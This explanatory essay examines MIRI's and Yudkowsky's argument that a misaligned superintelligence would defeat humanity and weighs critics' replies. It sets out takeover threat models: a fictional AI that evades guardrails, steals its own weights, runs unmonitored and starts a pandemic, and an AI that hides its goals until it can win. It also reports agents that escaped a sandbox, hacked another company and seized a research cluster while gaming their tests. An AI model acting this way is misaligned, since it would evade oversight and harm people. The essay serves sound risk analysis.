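# Why Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI think a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity

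## What MIRI claims and where it says so

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked for about two decades on how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it. Nate Soares, now its president, left Google to join in 2014 (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds an AI much more capable than people, using anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Part of that belief is that if such an AI existed and had the wrong goals, humanity would lose a conflict with it, whatever people did.

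In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. Takeover means AI gains control of the future against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

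MIRI has defined superintelligence in slightly different words, and the difference affects how much the claim asserts. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) wrote of AI that can substantially surpass "humans" in all strategically relevant activities. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses the word "humanity" instead. An AI that surpasses any one person, or any team, might still face eight billion opponents who own all the factories. An AI that surpasses humanity as a whole at military activity would beat humanity in a war more or less by definition. On that reading, the dispute is about whether anyone can build such an AI, and how far below that mark an AI could fall and still win.

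### Motive and ability

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, separates the parts of the argument most clearly. It makes five points: AI progress does not stop at human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be wrong; building a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this outcome. MIRI divides the fourth point into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to disempower and wipe out humanity, directly or as a by-product of something else, and that it would have the ability to do so.

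On MIRI's account, a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't have to hate people to want them out of the way. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and air, water, sunlight, food and human bodies are all matter or energy that has other uses. People are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI too strong to fear anyone might kill everyone through its industry. MIRI imagines self-replicating machinery whose waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI also rejects the economists' reply that a superior party still gains by trading with a weaker one. It answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had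 cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. A reader may doubt any of these steps, but the discussion from here on assumes them and considers only whether a superintelligence would be able to defeat humanity.

MIRI titles that part "ASI will be able to destroy us." It argues that a superintelligence would invent technology so far beyond ours that the conflict would resemble one between armies of different centuries. The superintelligence would therefore "very quickly" gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or power large enough to overcome all opposition. Such a lead would be enough for takeover, but extinction would follow only if the AI then used it in a way that killed people. MIRI's claim that everyone dies therefore also depends on its argument about the AI's motives.

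### Four texts, 2022 to 2025

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022 as a numbered list for readers who already accept the background argument about motives. Much of it concerns the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals, and the claim about the conflict is a short passage near the top. In the second entry, Yudkowsky asserts that an AI with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers "will not find it difficult" to reach overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure, given only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". Such a channel is any way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Further down the list, he adds that for an AI much smarter than people, producing outputs that humans look at is "probably" enough. He writes that losing to such a system looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead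 in the same second.

The claim is very strong, since "will not find it difficult" leaves humans no part in the outcome. But "sufficiently high" is left undefined, and the claim is hard to deny for *some* level of cognitive power.

The third entry partly specifies how capable a dangerous AI must be. Yudkowsky introduces the "first critical try", his term for the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone, after which nobody can correct a mistake. One of his examples is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Another is an AI that has any two-way channel to people and is smart enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". Neither has to be superior in everything, so as early as 2022 Yudkowsky placed the threshold for danger somewhere below full superintelligence.

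MIRI now hosts a copy of the list with a longer preamble, which gives background that readers in 2022 needed to know already. In the preamble, Yudkowsky writes that an AGI with no ultimate concern for human welfare is very likely to want to wipe humanity out, "given the opportunity". The rest of the list explains why he thinks it would get that opportunity.

The second text took the claim to a general audience. In March 2023 TIME ran Yudkowsky's op-ed "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". MIRI (2023) called it "our piece" and counted it as part of a shift toward broad public communication, so it is fair to read it as the institute's position as well as Yudkowsky's. He was answering an open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium on AI development. He argued that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", could very reasonably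 take thirty years or more, and that people who get it wrong on the first try can't learn from the mistake because they are dead. He concluded, without the qualifier "sufficiently", that everyone will die if we go ahead.

The op-ed also calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, a demand that is not on the list. Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI) shut down, every GPU sale tracked, and a ceiling on training computation that falls as algorithms improve. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nine months earlier, he had written that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thought then that restraint by powerful actors would only buy time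 unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. The op-ed comes close to asking for such a halt. His view of what a misaligned superintelligence would do had not changed between the two pieces.

*The Problem* is the institute's own statement. When Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, they said that it had been on MIRI's site since February and that they had written it independently of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish. Both are among the statement's six authors. It is more systematic than the list, but its wording varies. It first calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with current methods, and later "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene. The last part says, without qualification, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", whether the builder is a company,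 an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. This unqualified sentence is best read as shorthand for the more careful ones, since the same document includes a probability.

A plainer version of that sentence became the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and, according to MIRI's fundraising post for that year, became a New York Times bestseller. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose". The chapter's online companion, *We'd Lose*, on the book's website, lists the questions the printed chapter covers: how AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the argument relies on impossible technology, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to build. The companion itself is about why trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs would be "a dicey affair", a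 milder phrase than the chapter's title.

The book goes beyond the earlier texts in two ways. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls" in forecasting. They consider it an easy call who wins, but decline to predict how events will unfold because that is a hard call. In the story that fills the second part of the book, they also suggest that even an AGI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, given that it could copy itself at will and work faster than people without rest. This is a bolder claim than the one in *The Problem*, where the winner is always a superintelligence. An AI about as clever as a gifted person does not surpass humanity by definition, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument about copies and speed to show that it would win.

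### What "by default" covers

MIRI regularly calls extinction the default outcome or default consequence of building superintelligence, meaning the result if the builders use something like the field's current understanding and methods and nobody stops them.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is solvable in principle. In 2022 he wrote that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His concern is that people won't get unlimited retries. He does not claim that ordinary human science would fail if it had them and a century to work. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some pivotal piece of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. MIRI also expects that safe designs exist in principle, though it thinks finding one could easily take several generations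 of researchers.

MIRI thinks people can and should stop the development of superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that building it would not destroy us. It sees this as the main way to avoid catastrophe. This would require an effective worldwide ban and tight control over the resources needed to build superintelligence. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch". They would identify the relevant developers, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites, and settle in advance who orders a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes this will attract people who would not support a ban, because the same measures would help with smaller accidents, such as a swarm of malfunctioning AIs clogging the internet.

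MIRI thinks half-measures, such as oversight by the United States and a few close allies, would not prevent the default outcome. It also thinks putting the right people in charge would not be enough. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and judged that "by far the likeliest outcome" was still that everyone dies.

MIRI claims that humanity would be helpless once a misaligned superintelligence exists and can act on the world, which does not imply that human effort before then is futile. MIRI concedes that one could in theory keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground, with no network connection and no human contact, but objects that it would then be useless. Companies build AI to change the world and give it the access it needs to do so. The exception fits Yudkowsky's 2022 wording, which requires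 the AI to have *some* channel of influence. Once it has one, MIRI says, "the ASI has you". MIRI also thinks people will have trouble predicting when they are about to reach that point, which is one reason it opposes a wait-and-see policy.

### The figure of 90%

In *The Problem* MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the likelihood of extinction, without an aggressive near-term policy response, at "upward of 90%". This is a number for the entire case: someone builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, and it kills everyone. MIRI gives no separate figure for the last step. A lower bound is easy to extract, however. If extinction comes by this route, its probability is a product, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

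P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(everyone dies, if misaligned)

No factor can exceed 1, so a product above 0.9 requires every factor to be above 0.9. If the doubt were spread evenly over all three, each would be about 0.965. MIRI's leaders must therefore think humanity has less than a one in ten chance of surviving a misaligned superintelligence, and much less if they have any doubt about the earlier steps.

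A low overall estimate does not imply a low estimate for the last factor. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of getting the goals right could put the last factor at 99% and still have an overall estimate below 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years and called the existential risk "more than 50%". MIRI quotes both remarks, but we can't infer from either what Hinton thinks would happen in the conflict itself.

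### Restatements in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares still make the claim. On 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which reviews a year in which AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. They also gave away a thousand copies of the book and asked for "all hands on deck".

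In October Soares went on a podcast with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who asked whether the chance that humans won't be around in ten years was above 50%. Soares answered that it was more than 50% "that we don't have a decade", Gioino reports. This estimate allows for governments acting in time, so it isn't directly comparable to the older 90% figure, which excludes that possibility and has no deadline. Soares also said that a real escaped AI would probably move faster than the fictional one in the book.

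Soares also compared his confidence to that of someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, who is sure they will lose but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. His confidence is about what would happen if a misaligned superintelligence were built, and he does not treat building one as unavoidable. In the same conversation he said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable", and that with an unlimited budget he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

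## Why MIRI thinks greater intelligence would decide the outcome

MIRI expects the more intelligent side to win for three main reasons. A more skilled player usually wins even when nobody can foresee the moves. People who don't know the rules of a contest can't defend themselves in it. And a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than ours would soon have better technology.

### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

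Soares's comparison with Magnus Carlsen is a later version of an argument that Yudkowsky made in October 2008. In a blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either man's next move, he would have picked the best move he could find, which would have been the same for both. But he could predict the result, because believing that Kasparov was better meant putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. A game could prove him wrong.

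He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is sure they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows enough about the city.

Chess players have a formula for how sure to be. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

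1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91. A gap of 800, roughly the distance from a good club player to a world champion, gives 0.99. Only the gap matters, and one can work out the answer without knowing anything about openings.

MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, calling the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day look further ahead than people and take more information into account. MIRI adds that people would do worse against an AI in the world than at chess, because the world offers many more moves, and people might foresee a hundred lines of attack and still miss the one the AI uses.

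MIRI also expects the gap to be large, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and AIs have tended not to stay near the human level for long. Within a year, Go AIs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that the brain is nowhere near a hard limit on what a mind can do, because it has a limited number of cells, limited energy and slow signals.

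But Elo ratings describe chess players who start with equal forces, while humanity would start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, and the people to run them. Skill can make up for some missing material, which is why a strong player can give a beginner a rook and still win, but it can't make up for every deficit. A player with only a king can't checkmate anybody, so even a perfect engine could at best draw from that position, and it would lose to anyone who still had a queen and knew the basic endings. Nobody can work out from Elo ratings whether a newly built superintelligence's initial disadvantage would be small enough for skill to overcome.

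MIRI has to answer that an AI could gain resources from the human side during the conflict. If it can earn money, hire people or take over machines, it isn't limited to what it had at the start. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how an AI would obtain physical means, and the chess comparison doesn't support it.

Another problem with the chess analogy is that no superintelligence has a record of conflicts with humanity from which we could rate it. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post wrote that we trust Kasparov because his record shows that he beats ordinary masters. The reader found nothing mysterious in predicting a result without the steps. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you know how warm the room will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat also illustrates the point about material, because a room with a small radiator will stay cold on a cold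 enough night however good the thermostat is.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a different objection to the comparison. He thinks chess has misled people because its simple, predictable rules let a computer look ahead, and most real problems aren't like that. A reader replied that chess, with about 35 options at each move, is far too big to search by brute force. Programs play it well by discarding most lines and judging positions by rules of thumb, and later programs learned those rules by themselves. The reader added that an AI could play StarCraft, a war game in which each side hides its forces, better than almost all humans. This is a good answer to Lee, but it doesn't answer the objection about material, because StarCraft players also start with equal forces.

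### Losing to rules one doesn't know

Item 36 of Yudkowsky's list, which MIRI hosts, is about contests in which, unlike in chess, only one side knows the rules. His example is that people in the thirteenth century, even with the full and correct design for an air conditioner, couldn't have worked out why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits regularities that nobody yet knew. A liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, and releases it when a compressor helps turn the vapour back into liquid. Yudkowsky calls such a strategy "magic" in the restricted sense that you could see all of it and still not understand why it worked.

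Yudkowsky infers that the weaker side does worst where it understands least. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, because anyone can learn the complete game and force a draw. Human minds are at the other extreme. In optical illusions, hypnosis, mania and the afterimages that follow a bright light, the brain reacts to something in ways the person doesn't understand. He therefore expects people to lose to "magic" in a contest over their own minds.

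Lee thinks that people who talk like this misunderstand persuasion. He says we are most easily persuaded by people we trust, and more easily face to face than by phone or in writing, whereas an AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anyone. Events have since weakened part of this argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape human control, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the spread of AI companions, and cases of "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. They also point out that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened. So AIs can win some people's affection and unsettle others through conversation alone, but that is still far from getting a particular engineer or general to do a particular thing, which is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

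In TIME, Yudkowsky applied the idea of unknown rules to war, comparing humanity's position to the 11th century trying to fight the 21st. *The Problem* uses armies from the same two centuries. People in the 11th century had the same brains as people now. The 21st-century army's advantage comes from about a thousand years in which many people made tools, ran experiments, built industries and wrote down what worked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that technology wins wars, but much weaker evidence that intelligence alone would produce the technology quickly.

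The air conditioner example has a similar weakness. If there are laws of nature that people don't know, the AI would have to discover them before it could use them, and the data people have already collected may not be enough. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares base some of the "magic" on what nature already does. Grass makes more grass, and trees build themselves largely out of air. These examples show that the laws of physics allow self-copying solar-powered machinery, but not how long anyone would take to learn to build it.

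### Two hundred years a week

To estimate how quickly a superintelligence could advance, MIRI begins by picturing it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one of our weeks, each scientist would live through 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, which MIRI rounds up to two hundred years of scientific progress. At that rate, the thousand years of progress from the 11th century to the 21st would take the nation a little over five weeks.

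MIRI argues only loosely for the figure of ten thousand. It cites the speed of transistors, which switch millions to billions of times faster than synapses. But a program may need far more switching operations to produce a thought than a brain needs synaptic ones, so nobody can infer the speed of thought from the speed of the components alone. MIRI does leave a margin for error by claiming a speedup in the thousands rather than the millions.

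In Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a sceptical talk, the speaker says he needed years of growing up, school and university before he could give the talk, and asks why an electronic mind that redesigned itself wouldn't also have to relearn everything on a human timescale. AlphaGo Zero is a partial answer. According to MIRI, it started with no knowledge of Go and was better than any human player three days later, without having seen a single human game. The answer is only partial because a computer can play Go against itself as fast as its hardware allows, and every game is a perfect test, so AlphaGo Zero never had to wait for anything outside the machine.

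MIRI concedes that a scientist usually has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the problem at greatest length in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They imagine a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

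The same arithmetic applies to research. Let *p* be the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, because cells take time to grow and metal takes time to cut. If everything else goes 10,000 times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/10,000)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values, which surely differ from field to field.

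| Share of research time that stays fixed (*p*) | Overall speedup | Progress in one week | Time needed for 1,000 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 5 weeks | 200 years |
| 1% | 99 times | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 909 times | 17 years | 13 months |
| 0 | 10,000 times | 192 years | 5 weeks |

Two hundred years of progress a week therefore requires *p* to be practically zero. If *p* is as high as 1%, extra speed of thought hardly helps. A nation of scientists thinking a million times faster than people would get a speedup of 100, compared with 99 for the slower one. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on progress that fast. With *p* at 1%, the AI would be about a century ahead after one year, which is the difference between a biplane and a stealth bomber. With *p* at 20%, it would be four years ahead, and a side with all the factories might well overcome that lead.

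In most of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that *p* is small and that a clever enough mind would keep making it smaller. Sometimes thinking can replace a test altogether, as when AIs learn to control robots entirely in simulation. Sometimes the AI can find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable, or run many unreliable ones in parallel. It can also build something that does the experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, instead of ordering one drug after another from a laboratory, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them. Or it can take its ten best guesses, design a device that works whichever of them is right, and skip the tests. They compare the AI to the designers of a space probe, who plan for years because a failure could ruin the mission, whereas software engineers test constantly because tests are quick and easy. In their view,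 a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than we do would find any test slow enough to justify the kind of planning that goes into a launch.

Their historical examples are weaker than the general point. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take fifteen years and finished two years early because people kept improving the methods and equipment. Most of the mapping happened in the final two years. This shows that scientists can speed up the slow part of their work, but the project still took thirteen years. They also argue that science lost nothing by waiting for the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's general relativity, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Gravity is a very favourable case for their argument, because it has one compact theory and astronomers already had precise records to check it against. Designing a drug or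 a weapon depends on thousands of details that people may not have measured yet.

Yudkowsky also makes a more theoretical argument in the first item of his list. Each bit of information that a reasoner couldn't already predict can eliminate at most half the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. At that rate, twenty bits could single out one hypothesis from a million, so an ideal reasoner might learn from far less evidence than scientists use. But a measurement can't eliminate any hypotheses if all the remaining ones predict the same result, however intelligent the reasoner is.

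Lee illustrates the practical version of this objection with a rocket. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design one much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. He argues that simulation helps less than one might hope, because it rests on simplifying assumptions that have to be checked with physical tests. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification. One of his readers answered that engineers don't build trial skyscrapers, because they know enough about steel and concrete to get a new design right the first time. The reader added that a superintelligence could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough of them to stay ahead of people.

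That last reply is the best available to MIRI, and it shifts the dispute to particular technologies. Skyscrapers work the first time because engineers have already put up many buildings. Nobody has that kind of experience with something wholly new, such as a self-copying machine the size of a bacterium. MIRI expects an AI to favour this kind of machine because small things build, move and run experiments far faster than anything on a human scale. Once the AI had such machines, *p* could fall a long way, but the first ones would have to come from laboratories that run at human speed.

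Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, discusses this gap in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. It is less sure that enough brilliant AI workers could then produce molecular nanotechnology in a couple of years, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies are to build. Epoch doesn't conclude that physical bottlenecks will prevent this. It wants people to choose one technology, state what the AIs can do, and estimate how long they would take to build it.

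Epoch also argues that we can set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do without guessing its methods. If a billion AIs, each about as good as the top human experts, could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This is Epoch's reply to people who say that we can no more predict a superintelligence than a beginner can predict a grandmaster. MIRI's nation of scientists is a lower bound of the same kind, but it lacks the engineering estimate that would complete it. Epoch could think of only one public example of such an estimate, by Damon Binder, who found that a simple solar power system could double in size within weeks. Binder assumed an economy with abundant robot labour, which an AI at the start of a conflict might not have.

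### Intelligence and power

All three arguments assume that an AI's far greater intelligence would give it better access to power and resources than people have. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions this premise. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post had already distinguished intelligence, which is internal to an agent, from wealth, which is external, so an agent moved to a different environment keeps its intelligence but may lose its wealth.

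Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the distinction between an AI's capability and its power. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces the main disagreement to their diagram of the steps from rising capability to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI is automatically more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent greater capability from turning into greater power.

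Their point about tools is historically sound. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* takes the danger seriously and still attributes human power to cognitive abilities combined with inherited culture and technology. But the point is less reassuring about AI, which can use tools too. Part of what people inherit is written knowledge, and developers train AIs on enormous amounts of it. One of Lee's readers remarked that anyone who knew the latest published work in every field would probably have many new ideas, since researchers in different disciplines rarely talk to one another. Lee answers that much important knowledge isn't written down. It is scattered across companies, or is a skill that workers couldn't put into words. In Lee's view, an AI would have to ask people for it, and a firm would notice if its employees all began receiving oddly specific questions from a stranger. Another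 reader wondered whether large organisations were really so good at resisting phishing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move without justification from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The effects could be gradual only at first. MIRI gives a related answer, that no earlier technology was itself an intelligent adversary. Electricity spread slowly because people were slow to rebuild their factories around it, and it could not plan ways to get around them.

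Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they reject scenarios in which superintelligence arrives suddenly. So they don't predict that humanity would defeat the superintelligence MIRI describes, which in their terms would already have much of the power that capability alone doesn't bring. They and MIRI disagree about whether an AI that starts with little but its ability to think could gain that much power while people still control the laboratories, the money and the electricity.

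## Why MIRI thinks human countermeasures would fail

To defeat humanity, an AI that starts as a program on somebody else's computers would have to turn its access to those computers into physical power before people realised they were in a conflict, and then survive whatever they did to stop it. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to manage all of this, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

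### From a computer to physical power

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to become independent of human infrastructure, which would require a way to make things without human factories. His usual example, in the list that MIRI hosts, is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of bacteria or smaller, built with atomic precision. In his scenario, people who don't know whom they are working for make the first machines, which then copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread unnoticed, and kill everyone at once.

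Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model". He means that known physics already allows one technology that would be enough to defeat humanity, so a much cleverer designer would have that or something better. He isn't predicting that a superintelligence would choose this method.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think such machines are possible. Algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double in number in less than a day. Evolution produced them under handicaps an engineer wouldn't have. It rarely makes several changes at once if each is useless alone, and it builds mainly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape. Eric Drexler analysed stronger designs in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Yudkowsky and Soares say Drexler's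 deliberately cautious figures imply that tiny factories could double in number every hour.

A machine the size of a small alga would weigh about a trillionth of a gram. Ninety doublings would turn one such machine into about a billion tonnes of them. That would take less than four days at one doubling an hour, or three months at one a day. Real algae don't keep doubling like this, because they run out of light and nutrients and other creatures eat them. To multiply that much, a designed machine would also have to overcome such limits.

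Some critics doubt that anyone could build these machines. A contributor to *For FAI*, a forum discussion about whether nanotechnology helps or hurts the case for worrying about AI, argued that placing single atoms requires overcoming large binding energies. The equations that describe the process also become much harder to solve with every added particle. The contributor compared the task to building specific Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded, and wasn't sure that even a superhuman mind could do it. Yudkowsky and Soares also use a Lego analogy, but they compare ordinary chemistry to shaking the bricks and nanotechnology to placing each one by hand. The dispute is about whether anyone can build a tool small enough to place atoms that way. Cells assemble molecules without solving any equations, but they work with a limited range of materials, and nothing in nature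 makes diamond gears.

Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky cites this as a precedent, noting that the objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts proteins' shapes. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and nobody has comparable data on machines that don't exist yet.

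Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the first smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build nanotechnology, even if physics permits it. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem requires mostly thought and relatively little testing. They say their case doesn't depend on this guess.

In the scenario in chapters 7 to 9 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to show that an AI could win without an overwhelming technological advantage at the start. They don't assume that it can build things atom by atom. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the website Lawfare, summarises the plot. An AI called Sable gets past its guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic.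 It then improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and launches space probes.

The story makes one such route conceivable, but it can't show that an AI would complete it. Kraus points out that people could make takeover harder at every obstacle Sable overcomes, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories. Kraus also finds the humans in the story implausibly careless. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague.

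Companies do test their models, and governments are paying attention. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December over AI agents that hacked other firms, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Kraus was right that society would be somewhat more alert than in the book, but the regulators are responding to break-ins that have already happened.

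Without nanotechnology, an AI would also need people for longer. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chip factories depend on suppliers around the world. An AI that killed everyone might lose its electricity within days, so it would have good reason to keep people alive and working until machines could replace them. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI would have to grow into a whole civilisation before it became dangerous. They answer that the hard part is getting a computer to solve a problem at all, and that doing it quickly and at scale soon follows. This is a reasonable answer about thinking, because programs can be copied, but it doesn't extend to chip factories, which can't be copied that way.

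Still, an AI that needed workers could pay, deceive or threaten them. If people kept the power stations running for an AI they couldn't disobey, it would already have taken over, even if humanity survived. The AI might also manage with very little industry. Solar panels last for decades and many computer chips already exist, so a few robots could in principle scavenge enough of both to keep some AIs running while slowly rebuilding the other industry they needed. The robots would have to be able to repair one another without human help. The AI's dependence on infrastructure is therefore a better argument against a sudden attack on everyone than against humanity's eventual defeat. It would give people more time, but they could use that time only if they knew something was wrong.

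### Good behaviour until the AI can win

MIRI expects that humans wouldn't know an AI was misaligned before it moved against them. In the preamble to the list, Yudkowsky writes that a misaligned AI would want to give no sign of its real goals until it was nearly certain that it would win if it acted openly. MIRI adds that you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power from how they use power in a board game when they know you're watching.

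Suppose that, for an AI deciding when to strike, winning is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continuing to behave well is worth *v*. The AI does best to strike once its chance of success is greater than *v*. If it loses almost nothing by waiting, *v* is close to 1, and the first attempt that anybody sees will probably succeed. But if developers are about to retrain the AI or replace it with a newer model, it may lose its chance by waiting. In that case *v* could be low, and the AI might strike with a one-in-ten chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and people would learn of the danger from them. MIRI's prediction therefore fits an AI that can wait much better than one that is short of time.

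If the first attempt came from an AI able to kill everyone, it would be the "first critical try", and nobody could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weaker AIs would be a poor substitute, because an AI that people can safely test is "operating under a different regime". They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between safe and deadly AIs. If the danger grows gradually, methods that worked on one generation may still be useful for the next.

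People did get some warnings in 2026, and OpenAI describes the most serious one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During tests of hacking ability that July, agents running mainly on an unreleased model reached the internet from an environment meant to isolate them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on their tests, and most of the trouble came from tasks they couldn't solve. About 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

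OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shows that AIs too weak to defeat humanity can misbehave visibly, but also that people can fail to understand what they see. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the affair. None of this is evidence about whether a more capable AI would hide its goals until it could win, because nobody could have observed an AI that was hiding them successfully.

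### Pulling the plug

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common reply that people could switch off a dangerous AI. They write on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that "a smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue". Axios also reported, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), that there is no single plug to pull, because a powerful AI runs on many computers at once. President Trump, however, has said that we "always have something to stop them".

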